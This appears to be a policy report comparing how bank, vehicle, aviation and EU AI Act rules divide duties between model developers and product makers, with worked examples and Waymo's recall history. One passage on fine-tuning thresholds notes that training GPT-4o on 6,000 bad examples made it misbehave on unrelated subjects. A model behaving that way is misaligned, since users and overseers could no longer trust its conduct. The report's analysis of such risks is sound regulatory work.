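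The British standard for vendor models requires a bank to satisfy itself that the model has had the same validation as the bank's own models, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate its own use of the product. For a foundation model, the bank can properly do only the last of these without the developer's help. A British bank therefore has a stronger reason to press the developer for information, or to keep Product B away from important decisions. But neither the principles nor the PRA's powers over the bank oblige the developer to answer.

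Singapore's proposal deals with AI directly and would require a firm to list its uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Reliance is useful to measure for Product B because the same ranking is much riskier if staff never open the letters at the bottom of the list than if they clear the whole list every day. When MAS reviewed banks' practices in 2024, some banks were already running extra tests to make up for what their suppliers did not disclose.

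### How much firms depend on a few suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, surveyed UK financial firms about their use of AI in 2024, and 118 replied. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that a third of their uses of AI came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022, and that foundation models accounted for 17% of uses.

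Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of it and 34% a complete one. The Bank says this is largely because firms understood third-party models less well than their own. The 34% may be too high, since a firm that rents a chat model could understand how to use it without knowing how it came to behave as it does. Firms also expected risks to grow from "hidden" models, which are inside products that a firm buys, perhaps without knowing the models are there.

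The firms also named the three suppliers they used most for models, data and cloud computing.

| Type of supplier | Top three's share of all suppliers named, 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 18% | 44% |
| Data | 25% | 33% |
| Cloud computing | Somewhat higher than in 2024 | 73% |

These figures are shares of the names on firms' lists, and a small insurer's answer counts as much as a large bank's, so they do not show each supplier's share of the work or spending. The rise from 18% to 44% is still large for two years. Firms rated 71% of their foundation model uses as low in importance and 12% as high, which suggests that many firms could have managed without these models for a while in 2024. The old figures probably understate how much firms now rely on foundation models. The two regulators closed a newer survey on 31 July 2026.

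Smaller American banks may have less choice. Many buy their basic systems, such as the software that tracks accounts and payments, from a few companies known as core service providers. The OCC (2025) warned that consolidation among these companies and other essential suppliers, including AI suppliers, can weaken the pressure to offer community banks good products. A small bank may get its AI as a feature of its core system and never deal with the model's developer.

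### Direct oversight of suppliers

If hundreds of firms rely on one supplier, each firm can check the supplier but may still be unable to make it change anything. Regulators in Britain and the EU can therefore oversee the most important suppliers directly.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it concludes that a failure or disruption in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then demand information, commission expert reviews and give the supplier directions. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Financial firms remain responsible for their own use of these suppliers.

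The EU's equivalent is part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and also prescribes terms for banks' contracts with technology suppliers. That November, European regulators named the first 19 critical suppliers, which include the big cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic. An overseer can inspect a critical supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier refuses to follow them, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using the service.

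A 1962 law lets American agencies examine some companies that perform services for banks. In September 2026 the agencies proposed closer oversight of core service providers, which they said sometimes gave banks little transparency (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called on the UK government to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies. Growing concentration among model suppliers supports the committee's case. However, the legal test depends on how a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, and in 2024 firms rated few of their foundation model uses as highly important. The cloud companies host many of the models that banks rent, so a British regulator can already ask them how they would keep a hosted model available. It cannot use the same powers on a developer that the Treasury has not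 designated, although the developer is the company that knows how the model was trained.

### Outages and behaviour

Both regimes are mainly meant to deal with disruption, such as a cyberattack or a data centre losing power. The table shows how far they probably apply to a model from a designated supplier, assuming the British regime treats the model as part of a service important enough to affect the financial system.

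| What happens to the model | UK critical third-party rules | DORA oversight |
|---|---|---|
| It goes offline for a day | Covered | Covered |
| An attacker steals customers' letters | Covered | Covered |
| An update changes how it ranks letters | Perhaps, through the rules on managing changes | Perhaps, because overseers assess the quality of services |
| It has always ranked badly written letters too low | Probably not covered | Doubtful |

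Only the third row is uncertain. A critical supplier in Britain must assess and test changes to its important services before making them. Regulators could argue that a new version of a model is such a change, and that the tests should check whether it still does what customers use it for. The supplier could reply that the rule is meant to prevent disruption, and that its service was never disrupted.

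A change in a model's behaviour can do more harm than an outage. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability may be offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a bank uses the model to rank 2,000 hardship requests a month by urgency, and the requests arrive evenly over time, about two will arrive while the model is offline, and the delay will be short. Now suppose that 400 of the 2,000 are urgent, and that an update raises the share of urgent requests ranked too low from 3% to 8%. The number of urgent requests ranked too low rises from 12 a month to 32, even though the supplier still meets its availability target.

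Model behaviour can also threaten the whole financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that such concerns are part of why regulators are paying closer attention to AI. Powers over resilience are a clumsy way to deal with model behaviour, because whether a ranking is wrong depends on the bank's policy for helping customers, which the cloud company and the developer have probably never seen. A financial regulator could reasonably require the developer to report known faults and announce updates, and leave the bank to judge the ranking.

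### Product B after an update

If the model behind Product B gets that update in March and the developer doesn't announce it, the bank has the best chance of noticing. If staff have 500 old letters that they know to be urgent, they can run them through the assistant every week. Before the update, the assistant would rank about 15 of them too low, and afterwards about 40, a jump far too large to be chance. The test costs little, and waiting for complaints would take much longer because customers don't know where they are in the queue.

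British and American banks have different reasons to run such a test. A British bank that falls under SS1/23 should monitor the model's performance. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires it to check whether customers get good outcomes, including vulnerable customers such as those in financial difficulty. An American bank has no equivalent instruction in SR 26-2, because the model is generative. The OCC framework encourages examiners to ask about monitoring, but an examiner who found none would still need to identify a broken law or an unsafe practice before taking action. Laws against lending discrimination might apply if the people pushed down the list were mostly from one ethnic group, but they might not help people who simply wrote badly.

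In the EU, DORA requires the bank to manage the risk of depending on the supplier, whether or not the supplier is on the critical list. The AI Act's high-risk category covers credit scoring, but Product B may fall outside it because the bank uses it to decide who gets attention first, not who gets a loan.

The weekly test would not reveal a fault that was there from the start, because the number of errors would never jump. The bank would have to look for it, for example by having the model rank requests that differ only in style. If the rankings differed, the bank could switch models, change its instructions or go back to reading letters in order of arrival. It could find out whether the developer already knew about the fault only if the developer chose to answer or the contract required it to. An examiner with the same question would normally have to ask the bank.

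## Approval and responsibility in transport

In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new type of car, whereas a bank can start using new software and answer questions about it later. In the United States, the carmaker itself certifies that the car meets federal standards, and has to recall it if a dangerous fault appears. Britain is adding a scheme for self-driving cars in which a named company is responsible for how the car drives.

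The rules for Product C, the car with a bought-in driving model, also depend on whether a person is still in charge. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving under set conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather, and the driver may look away. The UN rules on driver assistance, reproduced in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, state that assistance systems "never replace the driver", so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. A carmaker could sell the same driving model as driver assistance this year and as an ADS two years later, but it would need far more evidence for the second launch.

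### Type approval in the EU and under UN rules

To get type approval, a carmaker presents a vehicle type to a national authority, which checks it with the help of a testing organisation. The carmaker answers to the authority for the whole vehicle, including parts it bought. The carmaker must therefore provide the evidence about Product C's driving model, even if only the supplier has it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, show that their safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, and report data from vehicles in use.

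On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places with type approval, such as the EU and Japan, which will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, and binds each country only after that country writes it into its own law.

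Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Without those objections, it would start at the end of January 2027, which fits the January date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

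The UN texts contain few fixed tests. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale. The authority audits the safety management system by examining how the company finds hazards, supervises suppliers and controls changes. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that this particular driving system is safe enough for its stated use. A carmaker with excellent procedures could pass the audit and still have a weak safety case, for example because it had hardly tested the model in snow.

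The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this idea and does not presume that any one approach is better. One carmaker might compare crash rates and another reaction times in simulated emergencies, so an authority would have trouble saying which car was safer.

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) notes that the duties extend along the supply chain to software developers. The carmaker will probably have to pass these duties on by contract, because the approval covers a vehicle and there is no certificate for the driving model alone. The authorities may also struggle to judge what they receive. A proposal to the UN forum, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that they "lack a frame of reference"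 for auditing how companies develop safety-critical AI.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for equipment such as brakes and windscreen wipers, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. If Product C has ordinary controls and meets the existing standards, its carmaker does not have to send NHTSA any evidence about the driving model before sale.

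A robotaxi without a steering wheel gets more attention from federal regulators because it breaks some of the old standards, so its maker needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the agency can attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them later. The same software in a car with a steering wheel would need no exemption, so federal review before sale depends more on the car's controls than on the risk from its software.

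NHTSA relies heavily on oversight after vehicles are sold. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Between June and the end of 2025, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated systems and 787 involving driver assistance. These totals are a poor guide to which is safer because they do not account for how far each kind of car drove. From June 2025 to July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

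Recall law can apply directly to a supplier. If a defective part is in vehicles from several manufacturers, both the part's maker and each vehicle manufacturer must report the defect. A supplier that sold a driving model to five carmakers could therefore have to report a defect in it, at least if NHTSA treats the model as vehicle equipment. The maker of a general chat model has no comparable duty to report to the FDA when a medical software company pays to use the model.

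In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, federal standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and know whether it passes. The United States voted for the UN texts, but it probably can't copy the UN approach directly into a federal standard, because a safety case depends on someone's judgement of an argument.

### The authorised self-driving entity in Britain

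Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step after vehicle approval. The government authorises a vehicle only if it decides that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to keep the vehicle safe throughout its use.

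While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities can fine the authorised company, order it to change the software, or suspend its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it was required to give, and senior managers can be prosecuted too.

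A driving software supplier could be the authorised company instead of the carmaker, and would then have to defend its own model with its own training records. If the carmaker takes on the role for Product C, it faces criminal penalties over information that only the supplier may hold. The carmaker would be unwise to accept the role without a right to see those records. The government has been aiming to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how much evidence it will want about a bought-in model.

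| | EU and UN type approval | US self-certification | British authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the driving model before use | The carmaker gives it to the approval authority | No federal requirement for an ordinary car | The authorised company gives it to the government |
| When the car drives badly | The carmaker reports and corrects the fault | The manufacturer recalls the vehicle or equipment | The authorised company answers for it |
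| Direct duty on the model's supplier | Usually only through its contract | Can include reporting defects | Full responsibility if it is the authorised company |

### What a safety case can claim about a learned model

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this car drives safely on motorways", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Engineers can often point to the lines of conventional software that carry out a requirement, but a learned model has no such lines, so the safety case has to rely on tests, training data and the design of the rest of the car.

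Two documents help carmakers build a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what the case should consider and calls for independent assessment, but does not set a minimum standard of driving performance. It also has companies choose indicators that would show, once the car is on the road, that a claim in the safety case was wrong. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of a dataset, from deciding what the data should contain to checking that it does.

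The carmaker can support some claims about Product C by itself. For others it needs the supplier's records.

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for a pedestrian at night in 2,000 simulated scenes | Test results | Carmaker |
| The car hands over or stops safely when snow begins | Track and road tests | Carmaker |
| A separate braking system catches the model's mistakes | Design of the car and fault tests | Carmaker |
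| The training data covered trams and level crossings | Inventory of recordings | Supplier |
| The test scenes were not among the training scenes | Search of the training data | Supplier |
| The model did not learn from recordings of bad driving | Selection rules and samples | Supplier |

The claims that need the supplier's records affect how far the others can be trusted. If the supplier trained the model on the same 2,000 night scenes, the model could get a perfect score by memorizing them. The carmaker can largely avoid this by filming its own test scenes. Gaps in the training data would be harder to find, because the carmaker would first have to think of the missing situation.

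A separate braking system can catch some of the driving model's errors even when the supplier keeps the model's details secret, but the two systems' errors may be correlated, like those of two clinical assistants built on the same model. Suppose the driving model misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The braking system misses one in 100 overall, but it misses half of the pedestrians the model misses, because both systems use a camera that low sun can blind. The car then misses one pedestrian in 20,000. If the errors were independent, it would miss one in a million. The safety case therefore needs tests of both systems under the same difficult conditions.

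Road testing before sale cannot settle whether a car driven by an AI model is as safe as other cars. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars' death rate was no higher. Crashes and injuries are more common and need fewer miles, but miles driven with an old version of the model are weaker evidence about a new one.

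### Driving models that carmakers buy

Wayve, a London company, trains neural networks that turn sensor data into driving decisions, and licenses the software to carmakers. Nissan plans to use it with its own sensing technology in ProPILOT, Nissan's driver assistance system, from the 2027 financial year. Nvidia supplies chips and driving software, including software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and publishes open-weight driving models called Alpamayo.

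Nvidia intends developers to fine-tune the Alpamayo models or distil them into smaller ones that can run in a car. An approval authority that examined such a car would find only the small model. Any flaw that the small model inherited from the large one would be hard to trace without records of the distillation.

The Nissan and Mercedes systems only assist drivers, who remain responsible for watching the road. This makes the first products easier to sell but postpones the harder question of how to divide responsibility. The companies have announced who supplies the software, sensors and chips, but they generally have not said who must hand over training records, investigate a crash or decide that a fault needs a recall. Private contracts presumably cover at least some of this.

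Nvidia describes running a conventional safety system in the car alongside its learned driving software. This is sensible for a carmaker that cannot inspect how the software was trained, because engineers can check conventional rules one by one. But the rules still depend on accurate information about the road, so sharing sensors between the two systems would weaken the protection.

### Waymo's recalls

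The robotaxi company Waymo develops its own driving system, runs the service and owns the cars. It has the weights, training data and driving logs, and can change the software without another company's permission. If lack of access were the main obstacle to fixing a learned driving system, Waymo should be able to fix its own easily.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled its self-driving system in 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

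*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, and that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways, without waiting for a recall. Companies need the department's permit to run driverless cars in the state. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department's concern about "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective steps. The order covers only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter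 notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In this respect, a state permit works much like the British authorisation, because it names a company and the regulator can restrict that company's operations within days.

Two federal recalls followed later in November, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. On 30 November, one of the faults still had no remedy. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now to address the closed-lane problem.

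In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an earlier Waymo software fix had worked. Waymo finished installing the fix in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* cites the agency's statement that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix.

The updates may have helped, but outsiders cannot calculate whether mistakes became rarer without knowing how many closures and school buses the cars met before and after. Even with full access to the model, Waymo did not completely remove either fault. Its claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which Rivers also cites, could still be true, because an average over all driving can look excellent while one uncommon situation remains dangerous. Road workers would therefore reasonably want the safety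 case to include a separate claim about construction zones.

Because Waymo controlled the whole system, it could take every car off freeways at once. If Product C began driving into closed lanes, the carmaker could switch off the feature if it had built in a way to do so remotely. It would then need the supplier to find the cause and retrain the model, and would have to test the new version before sending it to owners. Other carmakers using the same model might have the fault without knowing, unless the supplier warned them.

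### Certifying AI in aircraft

Aviation has the strictest version of approval before use. Aircraft software developers normally follow the DO-178C standard. They specify what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against it. They also trace the code back to the requirements and must remove or justify any code that serves none, because it might do something nobody intended. For the most critical software, tests must exercise the code's decisions thoroughly.

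Suppose an aircraft maker wants a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. The maker can write a requirement, such as detecting the runway from five kilometres away in rain, but cannot trace it to particular weights. The usual measure of test coverage, the share of code that the tests run, is also uninformative. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a handful of images can run nearly all of its code while barely testing how the network handles an unusual runway.

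A maker that starts with a model pre-trained on general internet images also inherits its ability to recognise dogs, furniture and thousands of other things that no aircraft requirement mentions. The maker can't remove these abilities the way it would remove unused code, and it may not know whether they affect the search for a runway. Training a small network from scratch on documented runway images would avoid much of this problem, but the maker would have to collect far more images.

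The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. The developer still writes requirements for the finished system, but also writes them for the data, checks that the data represents the aircraft's operating conditions, controls the training, and verifies the trained model again after installation. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, published in November 2025, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and leaves generative AI for later. An aircraft maker could apply learning assurance fully to its own fine-tuning data, but would need the general-purpose model's developer to document the pre-training.

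In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it plans to work within the existing safety system, start with lower-risk uses of AI and learn from them. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A fixed model is easier to approve because the tested version is the one that flies. Sandhu and colleagues report that the UN car rules similarly assume no learning in the vehicle that would change how it drives. Neither restriction covers what the model learned before the manufacturer bought it.

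### How the AI Act reaches cars and aircraft

Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight, do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. They can apply directly to medical devices. For vehicles and aviation, the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes later rules on AI safety components. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which still apply when a carmaker rents their chat model.

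This arrangement saves Product C's carmaker from having to get two overlapping approvals, and lets specialists adapt the requirements to vehicles. The disadvantage is that until the Commission writes the new rules, the carmaker has no direct duty under the AI Act to show that the driving model's training data was suitable. The phrase "take into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom over how strict to be.

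EASA's proposal is partly an attempt at this work for aviation. For cars, the UN rules could provide a starting point, but work on them began years before the EU passed the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) explains that the EU can adopt UN vehicle regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicts that the EU will bring in the new regulation soon after its adoption. Neither step alone would guarantee that the carmaker gets the supplier's training records.

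### Product C's two models

The table assumes that the carmaker sells Product C with automated driving on motorways, and that the voice assistant answers questions, sets destinations and plays music but cannot steer or brake.

| Stage | Driving model | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval once the UN rules apply | Safety management audit, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Cybersecurity and software-update rules for the car as a whole; no test of its answers |
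| US federal rules before sale | No test of how well it drives | No test of its answers |
| US federal rules after sale | Crash reports and recalls | Recall if it creates an unreasonable safety risk |
| British authorisation | A named company answers for the driving | Mostly outside the scheme |
| Monitoring under the UN rules | Prompt reports of serious events, and yearly safety data | No equivalent reports on its answers |

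If the carmaker sold the driving model as driver assistance instead, the model would face lighter rules, though still stricter ones than the assistant faces. The rules for the driving model and the assistant differ because of how the UN texts define the driving task. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the task includes perceiving the road, planning movements and controlling the car, but not choosing a destination or planning a route. Under this definition, an assistant that sends the car to the wrong hospital has not made a driving error.

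Light scrutiny is reasonable for most conversations with an in-car assistant, because the risk of a bad restaurant recommendation does not justify requiring a safety case. But a driver might ask whether it is safe to keep driving with a red oil-pressure light on, and the assistant might confidently answer yes. The carmaker also has less control over the less-tested model, because it rents that model, which can change without notice.

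The carmaker should look again at this division if it connects the two models. An assistant that can pass on "overtake that lorry" can give the driving system instructions, so the safety case should cover what happens when the assistant mishears. The carmaker could limit the assistant to a short list of commands and let the driving system refuse any that are unsafe, much as UpDoc's maker kept its chat function from calculating insulin doses. For warning lights, the carmaker could have the assistant read out the owner's manual word for word.

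## How the EU AI Act divides duties between model developer and product maker

Health, bank and vehicle regulators mostly deal with the firm whose product they supervise, and leave that firm to get what it needs from suppliers. The EU's AI Act also places some duties directly on the model developer. It regulates the model and the finished product separately, so a developer can break the law even if every product built on its model is safe.

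### Four roles

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role, and one company can have several.

| Role | What the company does | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| Provider of an AI system | Does the same with a complete system, or puts one into service under its own name | The medical software company | The bank |
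| Deployer | Uses a system under its authority for professional purposes | The hospital | The bank |
| Product manufacturer | Sells a product regulated by EU safety law under its own name | The medical software company, because the software is itself the device | None |

The bank is a provider as well as a deployer because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. The European Commission also interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include offering a model through an API, as a download or inside an application. The developer's location makes no difference, according to Article 2 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments. An American developer that rents its model to a German software company therefore has duties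 under the Act.

Model providers mainly have to document their models and comply with copyright law. Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, control the quality of training data, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate. Before sale, the system also needs a conformity assessment, which is a check against these requirements. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions.

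An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment.

### How a company takes over the provider's duties

Companies often rename, alter or repurpose a system they bought from someone else. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, determines when such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

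The simplest case is rebranding. If a hospital group puts its own name on Product A after the product has gone on sale, the group becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. The two companies can still divide the obligations differently by contract.

A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the software to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, these changes would probably make the retailer the provider. If it only extended the original software to applicants for all its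 jobs, its status would be less clear. Schnurr points out that the original provider can influence the result, because a broader initial assessment covers more of the changes that customers might make later.

The rule on changing a system's purpose matters most for general-purpose AI. A company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chat assistant, becomes the provider, even if it makes no technical change. For example, a reseller could become the provider of a high-risk medical system by adding the instruction "rate how urgently this patient needs care" to a note-taking assistant.

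The maker of Product A is a provider from the start under the ordinary definition, even without this rule, because it builds a new system around a bare model it rents. If the bank had bought Product B as a finished assistant from a software company, it could have started as only a deployer. It would then become the provider of a high-risk system if it began using the hardship scores to decide who gets a loan.

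In all of these cases, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but usually has to help the new one. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original provider what has happened.

Article 25 has a separate rule for AI inside physical products. Suppose a ventilator maker buys an AI module that detects blocked airways and sells it as part of the ventilator under its own name. If the module is a high-risk safety component, the ventilator maker is its provider, even though another company developed it. The same applies if the ventilator maker adds the module under its own name after the ventilator has gone on sale. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only adds convenience doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone.

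### Uses that nobody clearly chose

These rules work best when a company deliberately chooses a purpose. Schnurr describes a firm that gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff still rank job applicants themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience. It is unclear whether that makes the firm the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. A strict reading would make many ordinary employers providers, while a lenient one would exclude firms whose staff simply accept the assistant's comparisons.

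AI agents make the problem harder. An agent with access to a company's files might start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task, even though no one chose it for recruitment. Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to such systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes his paper, but the gap he describes is clear from the wording of Article 25.

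The Commission may close part of this gap by holding the original supplier responsible for how it markets its system. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Under the draft, a supplier that presents its system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would be treated as intending those uses, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the legal newsletter datalawgy. Banning those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the supplier's examples promoted them. A developer that advertises its chat assistant with pictures of nurses sorting patients could therefore itself become the provider of a high-risk system. This would help the maker of Product A less, because it would apply to finished assistants and that company rents only a model.

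### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

A product maker that alters a model can also become the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's guidelines limit this to large changes. The indicative threshold for fine-tuning is more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Engineers measure this computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate for training is

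*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model processes.

Suppose the maker of Product A switched to an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the Commission's guideline figure of 10²³ for recognising a general-purpose model that generates language. One third of the original training compute is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

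The maker now fine-tunes all of the model's weights on 100,000 consultations of 2,000 tokens each, three times over. That comes to 600 million tokens and about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold with the same number of parameters, the maker would have to train on a third as many tokens as the developer did, which is 5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion consultations of this length.

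A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. This duty could apply even if the company kept the altered model in-house. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, as Product B's ranking might.

A product maker that rents a model often can't calculate the threshold, because developers disclose little about the computing power they used. This seldom matters, because ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the threshold. The carmaker in Product C has even less reason to worry, because its driving model probably isn't general-purpose in the legal sense.

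The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the size of the training run, not the change in the model's behaviour. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on 6,000 bad examples made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects, and a run of that size would use far less than a third of the original compute. If the maker of a high-risk product damaged a model in this way, it would still be responsible for the finished system. Makers of other products would have neither the duties for high-risk systems nor those of a model developer. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

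### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have started that August.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that went on the market before August 2025 |
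| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the stand-alone uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products under Annex I |

Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

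Article 25 is in the delayed part of the Act, so the device maker will have no high-risk duties until August 2028, although the developer of Product A's model already has duties under the Act. The device maker may avoid high-risk duties for longer, because a system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, as do further units of the same system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and these could include a version of Product A for public hospitals.

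The amendments also let the Commission limit duties in the Act that duplicate product safety law. By 2 August 2027 it must specify which duties it will limit and for which products. It may limit a duty only if the product law provides equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Medical device law already requires risk management, so the Commission could probably relax the Act's risk management duties for Product A. The Commission may also limit Article 25, but relaxing the developer's duties under that article would be harder to justify, because device law puts most of its duties on the device maker and has no close equivalent to the developer's.

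### Vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Annex I lists medical devices in Section A and vehicles and aviation in Section B. Most high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, don't apply directly to Section B products, so the Act leaves the division of duties for Product C's driving model to vehicle law.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* wrongly gives aviation equipment, alongside medical devices, as an example of products whose high-risk duties start in August 2028. An aircraft supplier that relied on it could prepare for the wrong set of rules. The amendments also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law that apply by August 2028.

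### Which authority supervises whom

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The amendments also give the AI Office sole authority over an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

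The AI Office's exclusive competence does not cover Annex I products or some systems provided by financial institutions. If a model developer launched its own clinical assistant as a medical device, for example, national authorities would still supervise the assistant. This keeps sector specialists in charge of the product, but it splits the supervision of a single company between the AI Office and national authorities.

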